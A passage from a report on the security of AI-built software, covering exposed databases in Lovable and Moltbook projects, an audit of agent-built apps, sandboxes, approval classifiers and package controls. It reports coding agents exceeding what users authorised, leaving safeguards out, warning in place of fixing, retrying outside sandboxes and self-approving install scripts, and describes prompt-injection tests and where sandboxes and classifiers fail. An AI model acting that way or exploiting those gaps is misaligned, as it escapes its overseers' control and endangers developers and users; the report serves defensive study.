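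Palmer and a colleague then ran a script on 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It opened each homepage, recorded the page's requests and changed them to fetch all the data. The script found 303 addresses with inadequate rules in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and developers' keys for other services.

The true share of projects with weak rules could be higher, because the script did not sign in or look beyond homepages, and some of the 1,645 projects may have had no database. It could also be lower, because some of the 303 addresses may have returned data that was meant to be public, such as a product list, and Palmer does not say how many did. Three of the six published examples are functions that return keys or tokens, and row-level rules on a table don't control who may call such a function.

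Lovable acknowledged Palmer's report on 24 March and released a security scan a month later. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a rule existed, so a rule that let everyone in would have passed. When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, the rules seemed to work for signed-in users, but removing the sign-in information from a request gave full access. Palmer could then add a record marked as paid without paying.

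Palmer published the problem on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), in a Spanish government database, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government record, marks it as disputed because Lovable says its customers are responsible for protecting their applications' data.

Customers could have added the missing rules, but Palmer suspected that many did not understand them. Palmer also told Lovable that projects could lack adequate rules unless the user asked for them, so the platform's default was a large part of the cause. Because Lovable supplied both the agent and the default settings, the incident does not show whether the model omitted the rules on its own or because the platform's instructions did not call for them. Palmer did not scan comparable sites that people had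 built by hand, so there is no human rate to compare with the 10.3%.

### The Moltbook database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026. Its founder wrote publicly, "I didn't write a single line of code." The cloud security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found a public Supabase key in the site's code within minutes. The database had no row-level rules, so the key gave any visitor access to all of it.

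The exposed data included 1.5 million tokens that would let a stranger take over agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's. Visitors could also edit any post, so an attacker could have changed other users' posts to include instructions for the thousands of agents that read the site.

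Wiz reported the missing rules at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. By 23:29, Moltbook had secured the tables that held agents' tokens and owners' details, and by 00:13 it had secured the private messages. Wiz then found that it could still change posts, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. Six minutes later, Wiz found more exposed tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses from people waiting for a new product. Moltbook had secured everything by 01:00, less than three hours after the report. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had independently found the same weakness.

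Given the founder's statement, an agent very likely wrote the code connecting the site to the database. However, Wiz does not name the agent or publish the founder's requests, so it is unclear whether the agent recommended the rules and the founder ignored the advice. The founder was also responsible for launching the site without testing what a stranger could read. Wiz suggests that AI assistants should turn on row-level rules by default when they create a Supabase database. A forgotten rule would then break the page instead of exposing the data.

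### An audit of 200 live applications

Two incidents are too few to show how common such weaknesses are. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports an audit of 200 live web applications that agents had built almost entirely.

The researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, such as the `.claude` settings folder, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed very small and very large projects, tutorials, and projects without proper documentation. They kept only projects where an AI tool had made the first commit and where at least 90% of the commits and at least 90% of the lines of code were marked as an AI tool's work. Of the remaining 9,041 applications, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and they picked 200 of these at random.

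The researchers audited each application four times, using two agents with two sets of security instructions each. After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced, they had 2,125 candidate flaws. Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach each one and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which left 1,287. Two researchers independently reviewed these and accepted 1,186 as exploitable.

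The audit probably missed few flaws. Two outside specialists reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing its results and found no additional flaws. The audit also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%, 95% interval about 86% to 94%) had at least one flaw. The applications averaged nearly six flaws each, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical. The most common type was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not. It made up 29% of the flaws and affected 64% of the applications. Injection flaws, such as SQL injection, affected 54%, and weaknesses in login and identity checks affected 51.5%.

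Most of the 1,186 flaws were in code. Configuration accounted for 135 (11.4%), 63 of which were supply-chain failures, a group that includes published secrets and outdated packages. Only one of the 339 access-control flaws was in configuration. Missing row-level rules may still be common. Deng and colleagues do not report them separately, and such rules often sit in database scripts that could count as backend code.

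People can easily miss configuration flaws when they review only an application's code. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a leak from Claude Code that came entirely from the packaging configuration, while the application code was sound. This does not establish that an agent wrote the configuration.

### What led to the flaws

Deng and colleagues sorted the flaws by how they seemed to have arisen:

| Likely cause | Flaws | Example |
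|---|---|---|
| A necessary safeguard that nobody requested | 658 (55.5%) | A page displays outside text without neutralising scripts in it |
| A design meant for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) | The browser stores access tokens in an easily reversed encoding |
| A protection added in only some places | 110 (9.3%) | A new set of functions requires a key, but 11 older functions do not |
| A repair that weakened a protection | 100 (8.4%) | A login with fixed credentials bypasses a login error |
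| A security step left to the user | 72 (6.1%) | The owner publishes database backups with the code |
| Temporary work that nobody finished | 50 (4.2%) | The login accepts a user without checking the password |
| An invented technical detail | 13 (1.1%) | The encryption relies on a function that does not exist |
| An insecure instruction | 9 (0.8%) | The project's notes ask for a secret key in the code, hidden by a simple cipher |

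Only about one flaw in 12 came from a repair that weakened a protection, the cause most similar to the shortcuts that agents took after errors in the Cornell experiment. Most of these flaws therefore seem to have arisen without an error. Far more often, the agent built what the user described and left out a safeguard that nobody had mentioned.

These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers worked from the code, its comments and the commit history, which may not record the conversation between the user and the agent. If an agent warned about a missing safeguard and the user told it to continue, the flaw could look like one that nobody had noticed.

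### Giving agents the same tasks again

To test what might prevent such flaws, Deng and colleagues restored 70 projects to their state before a flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature. They ran each task three times with each of eight combinations of model, prompt and harness, for a total of 1,680 runs. With GPT-5.6 Terra and a short request, the flaw returned in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). This is not the rate for ordinary work, because all 70 tasks had already produced a flaw once.

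Asking for production-ready code cut the rate to 11.0%, and loading a security skill file cut it to 11.9%, a difference of two runs. Asking the agent to review its own changes (23.8%) or using the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol (26.2%) barely helped. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna reintroduced the flaw in 39.5% of runs.

A longer request with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that the agents followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* relays advice to give AI tools more detailed instructions. Deng and colleagues' result suggests that this can backfire if the details describe how to build a feature but not how to protect it.

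In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. A user who cannot judge the warning may publish the application anyway.

### Would people have done better?

The audit included no applications built by people, so it cannot show that agents made these applications less secure. Broken access control affected 64% of the applications in the audit, compared with 3.74% in figures that Deng and colleagues list from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks web security risks. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly, and OWASP's data differ in scope and in how testers looked for flaws.

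A fair test would run the same four audits on live applications of similar size and age, built without agents by people with similar experience. A beginner working without an agent might omit row-level rules as often as an agent does, or might never manage to put the application online. In the second case, agents would be adding insecure applications that would not otherwise exist.

### Published vulnerabilities linked to AI tools

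Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for AI involvement in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of all kinds, including weak settings. One of its cases is qui, a program that trusted requests from any website.

For each published vulnerability, the researchers' software looks for the commit that fixed it. It then uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, a language model checks whether the AI-written code helped cause the flaw.

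Georgia Tech counted about 18 such cases in 2025, starting in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. Together with the 2025 cases, these add up to 74, the total that The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives as of 20 March, so the March figure does not cover the whole month. The tracker's dashboard lists 78 cases up to 24 March, when its coverage ends.

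The rise does not show that AI-written code became less secure, because people were also publishing far more of it. Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. The numbers are also so small that a single project can strongly affect them. Half of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard come from OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose users install skills from ClawHub.

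The totals are probably too low. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories they scanned, and many AI-written changes carry no signature. Copilot's inline suggestions leave none, for example, while Claude Code normally adds one. This helps explain why Claude Code accounts for 27 of the 35 cases in March, and it means the counts are not a valid way to rank the tools by security.

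Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. Zhao's main example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories but only about 20 confirmed AI cases, because its developers removed most of the signatures. Other projects may not have relied on AI as heavily or removed as many signatures, so the estimate is very rough.

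Some of the 78 cases may also be wrong. The last commit to change a line may only have moved or reformatted an older mistake. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls automatic attribution unreliable and says that using agents to do the tracing reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. A signature also covers a whole commit, so a person may have written the faulty line in a commit that an agent signed. The project's GitHub page calls its numbers "a strict lower bound", which would be true only if every listed case were correct.

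The 74 cases came from 43,849 advisories, or fewer than two in a thousand. This low share does not show that AI-written code is far safer than human code, a conclusion Zhao rejects as not credible. An advisory without a detected signature may still involve AI. Agent-written code is also mostly recent, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

### Comparisons with human commits

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares agents and people directly, but for bugs of all kinds. For each bug fix by a person, the researchers checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made it a third as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. The ratios for the agents OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56.

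This is evidence against the idea that agents generally introduce more bugs than people, but the method is crude. The previous commit to a file may have nothing to do with the bug. The researchers also counted only fixes by people, so the comparison leaves out any agent mistakes that developers asked agents to repair. Agents seem to make many repairs, since 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained words that suggest a bug fix, 1.32 times the human rate in the same projects.

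On security, however, *SWE-chat* found that vibe-coded commits introduced vulnerabilities at a higher rate than commits written by people alone. Commits that people and agents wrote together introduced only 0.15 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, close to the rate for people alone, perhaps because people were more closely involved. These figures come from a static scanner that checked only the files each commit changed, so they do not cover rules missing from a live database.

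## Sandboxes and approval prompts: what confinement prevents

Makers of coding agents limit the damage from unsafe commands in two main ways. A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. An approval step makes a risky action wait until a person or a second model allows it. Both can protect the developer's computer and passwords, but neither checks whether the code the agent writes is secure.

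### How the operating system enforces the limits

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap, a similar tool for Linux. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to each shell command and to every program the command starts. If one of those programs tries to write to a forbidden folder, the operating system blocks the write and returns an error.

The harness applies a permission rule to the text of a command before the command runs. The text `npm install` is the same whether the packages are harmless or malicious. The sandbox, by contrast, limits what programs can do while they run.

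Sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested server against a list of allowed domains. By default, it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a program sends to an allowed server. It also leaves certificate verification to the program, so an agent can still turn that check off when connecting to an allowed domain.

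A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. If the network is open, a hostile program can read the developer's SSH keys and send them to an outside server. If the program can write anywhere, it can change system files or the agent's settings so that later commands have wider access, including to the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gave this reason for combining the two limits when the company introduced its sandbox.

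### What stays open by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even in those folders, the sandbox blocks changes to certain files, such as Claude Code's settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Users can list credentials to hide, but Anthropic supplies no ready-made list.

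Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file-editing tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. On Windows, everything runs outside it unless the user runs Claude Code in a Linux environment. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has configured it to stop. To confine everything within one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's separate sandbox tool or a container.

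Codex's sandbox is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Cursor's recommended default runs shell commands in a sandbox when they can work there and sends the rest to a classifier, according to its *Run Modes* page. Both sandboxes leave most files readable. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes this for Codex, and Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists the user's SSH key folder as readable by default. Since October 2026, Cursor has offered a stricter setting that requires approval before the agent reads files outside the project.

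| Default | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On | On, for commands that can work in it |
| Commands can write to | Project and temporary folder | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Most of the computer | Most of the computer |
| Network inside the sandbox | No domains until someone approves them | Off | Common package registries and code hosts |
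| Who decides on exceptions | A classifier, on Pro, Max and Team plans | The user | A classifier |

Cursor's built-in list of allowed hosts includes `sh.rustup.rs`, from which many people download the Rust installer and pipe it into a shell. The sandbox therefore doesn't prevent that habit, though it limits where the script can write.

A sandbox can also cause errors that make an agent look for a way around it. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS some tools fail certificate verification inside it. Claude may then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. Users can forbid such retries, but an agent that runs into an error may take another shortcut, as many did in the Cornell experiment.

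### One malicious install script in two sessions

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to set up a project, and one of the packages has a malicious install script. The script looks for her SSH keys, sends them to the attacker, adds itself to her shell's startup file, and changes the project's source code.

Without a sandbox, the script has the developer's own access to files and the network, so it can do all of this.

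With the sandbox on, someone must approve the install command's access to npm's registry, because the list of allowed domains is empty. The package then downloads and its script starts under the same limits as the install command.

| What the script tries to do | No sandbox | Claude Code's sandbox, default limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH keys | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless she has hidden them |
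| Send the keys to the attacker's server | Succeeds | Fails, unless someone approves the server |
| Add itself to the terminal's startup file | Succeeds | Fails |
| Delete files in her other projects | Succeeds | Fails |
| Change this project's source code | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The result in the second row depends on how she runs Claude Code. In manual mode, she sees a request for an unfamiliar address and has to refuse it to block the connection. In auto mode, the agent lists the addresses that a command needs, a classifier reviews the list, and the proxy blocks all others. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy allows unlisted addresses unless she has turned on a strict list.

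In Codex, the install needs approval because network access is off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a request as asking to run the action outside the sandbox, so approving it can also remove the limits on the install script. In Cursor, the install can run inside the sandbox without a prompt because npm's registry is on the default allowlist. That list also includes github.com, and Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let stolen data leave the sandbox.

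Zhu and colleagues tested a similar case, in which installing a package triggered a script that sent data to an attacker. Without network isolation, the attack succeeded in all ten Claude Code runs, and the agent passed 96% of the checks on its work. With isolation, the attack never succeeded, but the agent passed only 76%. In the run they describe, isolation also blocked the package registry, so the package was never downloaded. Allowing access to only the registry might have let the agent pass more checks, but the script would then have run inside the sandbox.

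### Approval prompts and fatigue

An approval prompt protects the developer only if she reads the command and understands what it does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but this may be only because they prefer a different design.

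An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence of fatigue. During a programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so these rates may understate how careful people are at work.

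People also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts, because a command that can do little damage doesn't need approval. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

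### Letting a model approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most approvals to a classifier. Anthropic made this mode the default on Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something dangerous. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the harness returns the decision to the user.

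In Anthropic's published tests of its two-stage classifier, the fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. A slower check of the blocked actions reduced these false alarms to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

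The next table applies the 0.4% and 17% rates to 1,000 actions. The number of dangerous actions is an assumption, because nobody has published how common they are in ordinary work.

| Dangerous actions in 1,000 | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
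| 50 | 41.5 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 92% |

If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are false alarms, and users could learn to ignore them. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous actions gets through is about 84%, or about 44% at the lower miss rate of 5.7%. A sandbox can limit the damage from those misses.

The 17% miss rate for dangerous actions is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, giving a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. After two weeks of work with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

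Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), far more than the paid testers did. A tester had approved 800 of those 937, and testers stopped only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. The other 110 got past both, so adding these testers as a second check would have helped very little. But Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step back for someone who carefully reads every command.

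Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which users have to turn on. It reviews only actions that need approval, such as those that leave the sandbox. In an example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way forward four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues did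 not use the same cases as Anthropic, so the two companies' rates do not show which reviewer is better.

Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for its classifier to prevent. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against Codex, but that setup also had no sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

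### How much protection ten mechanisms provide

Zhu and colleagues compared the security mechanisms of 40 harnesses and identified ten types: network isolation, read-only mode, limits on file paths, lists of allowed commands, lists of forbidden commands, permissions for external tools, filters for malicious instructions, trust settings for projects, activity logs, and automatic approval, which removes a safeguard.

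Of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism, 205 were confirmed to exist, 83 were confirmed not to, and the other 112 could not be settled. Users had to turn on 109 of the 205 themselves, so a product can offer a safeguard that many of its users never enable.

They then tested nine of the mechanisms, leaving out activity logs, in 2,500 runs. The runs used six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, with the same model, GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks that each contained an attack. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result with the mechanism off, then on.

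| Mechanism | Attack checks that succeeded | Work checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
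| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Trust settings for projects | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for malicious instructions (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

The percentages are shares of individual checks on a task, not of finished tasks. Each mechanism had its own tasks, so ranking the rows against each other is misleading. Because every task contained an attack, the first column does not estimate the risk in ordinary work.

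Network isolation prevented nearly all the measured attacks but also blocked much legitimate work. Of the 162 work checks lost, 161 required a network connection, while results on local code hardly changed. Read-only mode had a similar drawback, because most of the failed checks required the agent to change something. The forbidden-command list improved the agents' work, mainly because it blocked some attacks that would have spoiled the reports they had to produce.

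The averages combine very different results from different products. Limits on file paths cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Project trust settings caused failed work checks only in Gemini CLI, which would not start in an untrusted project. The other four harnesses in that comparison passed every work check.

The test compared automatic approval, which ran actions without any review, with a setup in which a separate model decided on each request. The result therefore supports having a reviewer and is not evidence against auto mode, which has one. It also provides little evidence about human approval, because no people took part.

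### Protecting the machine and protecting the product

The function from the earlier example sends visitors files from an uploads folder without checking the file name. The agent writes it inside the project folder, where the sandbox allows changes. The edit needs no network connection and damages nothing on the developer's computer. Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip auto mode's classifier because developers can review them later. Codex's reviewer doesn't check the edit either, because it evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

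The flaw becomes dangerous when the company puts the application online. A visitor can then use the flaw to read files on the company's server, which the sandbox on the developer's computer does not protect.

The agents in the ETH Zurich experiment had no internet access but still copied flaws from existing code. Cutting an agent off from the internet does not remove the bad examples in the files it is working on.

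Weak settings in online services can get through in the same way. An agent that creates a database needs to contact the database company, so the user has to allow that address. The sandbox then lets the request through whether or not it includes row-level rules. Auto mode's classifier may review the command, but it mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. It is more likely to stop an agent from turning off an existing protection, since its default rules cover actions such as disabling logs. In the audit of 200 live applications, however, more than half of the flaws were missing safeguards that nobody had requested, so there was often no suspicious action to block.

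A malicious package can threaten both the developer's machine and the product. The sandbox limits the install script while the agent works, but the package can remain in the project. When the developer later starts the application from her own terminal, the package's code runs with her full access. If she publishes the application, the package may go with it. Changed build scripts carry the same risk. Docker's *Default security posture* notes that changes an agent makes to project files in its sandbox appear on the developer's computer immediately.

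Someone therefore has to check the agent's work before running it outside the sandbox or publishing it. OpenAI advises developers to review and test Codex's changes as they would any other pull request. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that agents soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly. They recommend automated code review as an additional check.

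## Enforced rules for commands and packages

In June 2026, Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, published a hook that stops Claude Code from piping a download into a shell. Claude Code passes each shell command to the hook as JSON before running it. The hook copies the command into a temporary file and scans it with the code scanner Semgrep. If Semgrep finds the forbidden pattern, the hook blocks the command and returns a message telling the agent to download the script, inspect it and then execute it. Otherwise, the command runs as usual.

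Semgrep breaks the command into programs, arguments and pipes, much as a shell does. The rule looks for a pipe with `curl` or `wget` on the left and any of ten shells on the right, so the address, options and line breaks make no difference. Semgrep's ready-made rule covers only `curl` piped into `bash`. Searching the text for `| bash` would be simpler, but it would miss `|bash`, written without the space, and block a harmless command that only prints a warning about `curl | bash`.

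Monperrus tried the hook on seven commands. It blocked the five that piped a download into a shell: `curl` into `bash`, `sh` and `zsh`, and two ways of piping `wget` into `bash`. It allowed one command that saved a script to a file and another that printed "hello". The tests confirm that the hook blocks the pattern it targets, but they don't show how often it would interrupt ordinary work or what an agent would do after a refusal.

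The hook stops one form of command and does not show that a downloaded script is safe. An agent can still save the script and run it in a second step. As published, the hook also blocks every command if Semgrep is missing, but allows every command if the machine lacks `jq`, the tool it uses to read the JSON.

Hooks can cover other commands too. The online guide Agentic Software Engineering gives an example hook that blocks `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders without asking. A similar hook could block `chmod 777`.

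### What each package control catches

An existence check catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum. If an attacker publishes a malicious update, the project keeps its recorded version until someone updates the lockfile. A lockfile offers little protection when an agent adds a new package, because the package manager records whatever the agent chose.

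A company can also run an internal registry that serves only approved packages. This blocks a package whose name an agent invented, even after an attacker has registered that name, as long as nobody approves the package by mistake. The drawback is that someone must review every new package and its dependencies.

*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a less strict arrangement. The company's proxy lets npm and PyPI releases through once they are seven days old, blocks any version on a list and records who downloaded what. Jurković preferred a proxy to settings in each project because a colleague's laptop or a forgotten build file may not use those settings. A proxy also suits agents, because they can often edit a project's settings but not a company server. It works only if the agent cannot contact the public registry directly.

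Disabling install scripts prevents a package from running its own code during installation. Developers can approve individual packages that need a script, for instance to compile part of their code. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says that most packages compromised in the past used these scripts. But malicious code can also run after installation. Jurković cites a compromised release of the Python package litellm from October 2026, whose code ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used litellm.

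A waiting period gives other people time to find malicious versions. Some tools also check for known malware. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Composer, the PHP package manager, does this by default, that uv offers it as an option, and that npm now scans packages at publication.

### Current defaults

Waiting periods spread quickly in 2026, but most package managers leave them off until the user sets one.

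| Tool | Used for | Default waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | JavaScript | None |
| pnpm 11 and later | JavaScript | One day, with a fallback to newer versions |
| Yarn 4.15 and later | JavaScript | One day for new projects |
| pip 26.1 and pipx | Python | None |
| Bundler 4.0.13 | Ruby | None |
| Composer 2.11 | PHP | None |
| Cargo, from Rust 1.100 | Rust | None |
| Dependabot | Proposing updates on GitHub | Three days, except for security updates |

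npm has offered a waiting period since February 2026, but Robert notes that it is off by default. InfoQ (2026) describes pip's version as an option that the user adds to a command, and pipx's *Dependency cooldown* explains how pipx passes the same setting to pip or uv. Shibata (2026), in *Cool down before you install*, and Gooding (2026), in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, describe the Bundler and Cargo features as opt-in. Yarn (2026) announced its one-day default in May, and GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced the three-day one in July.

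The main JavaScript package managers now have safer defaults for install scripts. pnpm stopped running them automatically in January 2025, and npm did the same in July 2026 with version 12. The npm change also covers packages that list no install script but would make npm compile code, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

npm 12 also refuses dependencies from Git repositories or web addresses unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. This default would have blocked PhantomRaven's main technique.

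pnpm's one-day wait gives little protection against invented names. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* explains that if no version is old enough, the built-in wait lets pnpm install a newer one anyway. An established package usually has an older version to use instead. A newly registered one does not, so pnpm can install it minutes after an attacker publishes it. Robert's claim that pnpm 11 installs nothing less than 24 hours old is therefore wrong for these packages.

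Setting the wait explicitly, even to the default of one day, makes it strict. According to the release notes for pnpm 11.1.3, an automated build then stops with an error if a version is too new, while a person at a terminal can approve it.

Small configuration mistakes can also defeat a waiting period. Holloran points out in *Dependency Cooldowns* that pnpm measures the period in minutes, npm in days and Bun, another JavaScript tool, in seconds. A value of 1440 means one day in pnpm, nearly four years in npm and 24 minutes in Bun. Nesbitt mentions an older version of pnpm that ignored the setting. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for any setting they do not recognise.

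The tool also needs a trustworthy publication date. *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026) says that Composer added its waiting period late because publishers controlled the dates in its package data and could make a malicious release look old. By default, pnpm, Bun and Bundler accept packages from registries that provide no date.

### A detector for names that already exist

*Names Can Hurt*, the August 2026 study of small local models, tested a detector that does more than check whether a name exists. The researchers wrote 300 requests for Python code. About 140 were ordinary tasks, about 55 involved uncommon libraries, and 105 were meant to make the models invent names.

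The detector takes package names from the import lines and install commands in the model's code and checks them in two layers. The first layer looks up each name on PyPI. If the name isn't there, the detector looks for it in a table of 24 modules whose package names differ from their module names. The second layer examines packages that do exist. It uses ten features, but relies mainly on how many maintainers the package lists and whether it links to GitHub.

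If the detector flags a name, the model tries again. If the second attempt also fails, a larger model takes over. Llama 3.1 8B passed on its first attempt for 186 of the 300 requests and on its second for another 28. Llama 3.3 70B then fixed 14 of the 85 failures passed to it, bringing the total that passed to 228 (76%). The larger model often repeated the smaller one's invented names, and the researchers suggest a fallback from a different model family.

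The 76% counts answers the detector accepted, including any with bad packages that it missed. The paper also reports that its system cut the failure rate from 79% to 28.7%, but much of this drop came from fixing the detector rather than from better package choices. The detector version used for the 79% figure had mistaken ordinary words such as "github" for package names.

Across 385 runs, including those by the larger model, the detector flagged package names 179 times. In 90 of those cases, the name existed on PyPI. The researchers conclude that half of the hallucinated names were already registered, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of well-known ones, but they did not check each package, and some may be legitimate.

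Another reason the figure is probably too high is that the detector can flag correct import lines as hallucinations. Of the 90 flags, 54 concern six names that are correct module names for real packages. The most common is `pil`, with 36 flags. A program that uses the image package Pillow correctly contains `import PIL`, but PyPI also has an entry named `pil`. The detector consults its table only for names missing from PyPI, so it can flag this correct line. If all 54 flags came from correct import lines, 36 of the remaining 125 flags (29%) would concern registered names.

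Even so, an existence check is not enough, because it also accepts real but wrong packages such as `tabula`.

The second layer could be much simpler. A rule that accepted any package with either a listed maintainer or a GitHub link did about as well as the full classifier. But the test sets contained only 2 to 12 hallucinated names per model. The researchers also did not test packages designed to fool the detector, and an attacker could easily add a GitHub link.

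### One new name under a seven-day wait

Suppose an agent invents an npm package name that an attacker registered two days ago. The package's only version contains a malicious install script and other malicious code that runs when a program uses the package. The table shows each control applied on its own.

| Control | Result two days after registration |
|---|---|
| Existence check | The name passes |
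| Lockfile | The package manager adds the package to the file |
| Approved internal registry | The install fails unless someone has approved the package |
| Install scripts disabled | The script does not run, but the package's other code can run later |
| pnpm's built-in one-day wait | The package installs |
| Seven-day wait, set explicitly in pnpm | The install fails |

pnpm also reports an error when a package has an unapproved install script. However, an agent can approve the script itself, because pnpm's approval command works without a prompt, as Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, notes. A developer could use a hook to block that command. The list of exceptions to pnpm's waiting period is also in the project folder, where agents can usually edit files, even in a sandbox.

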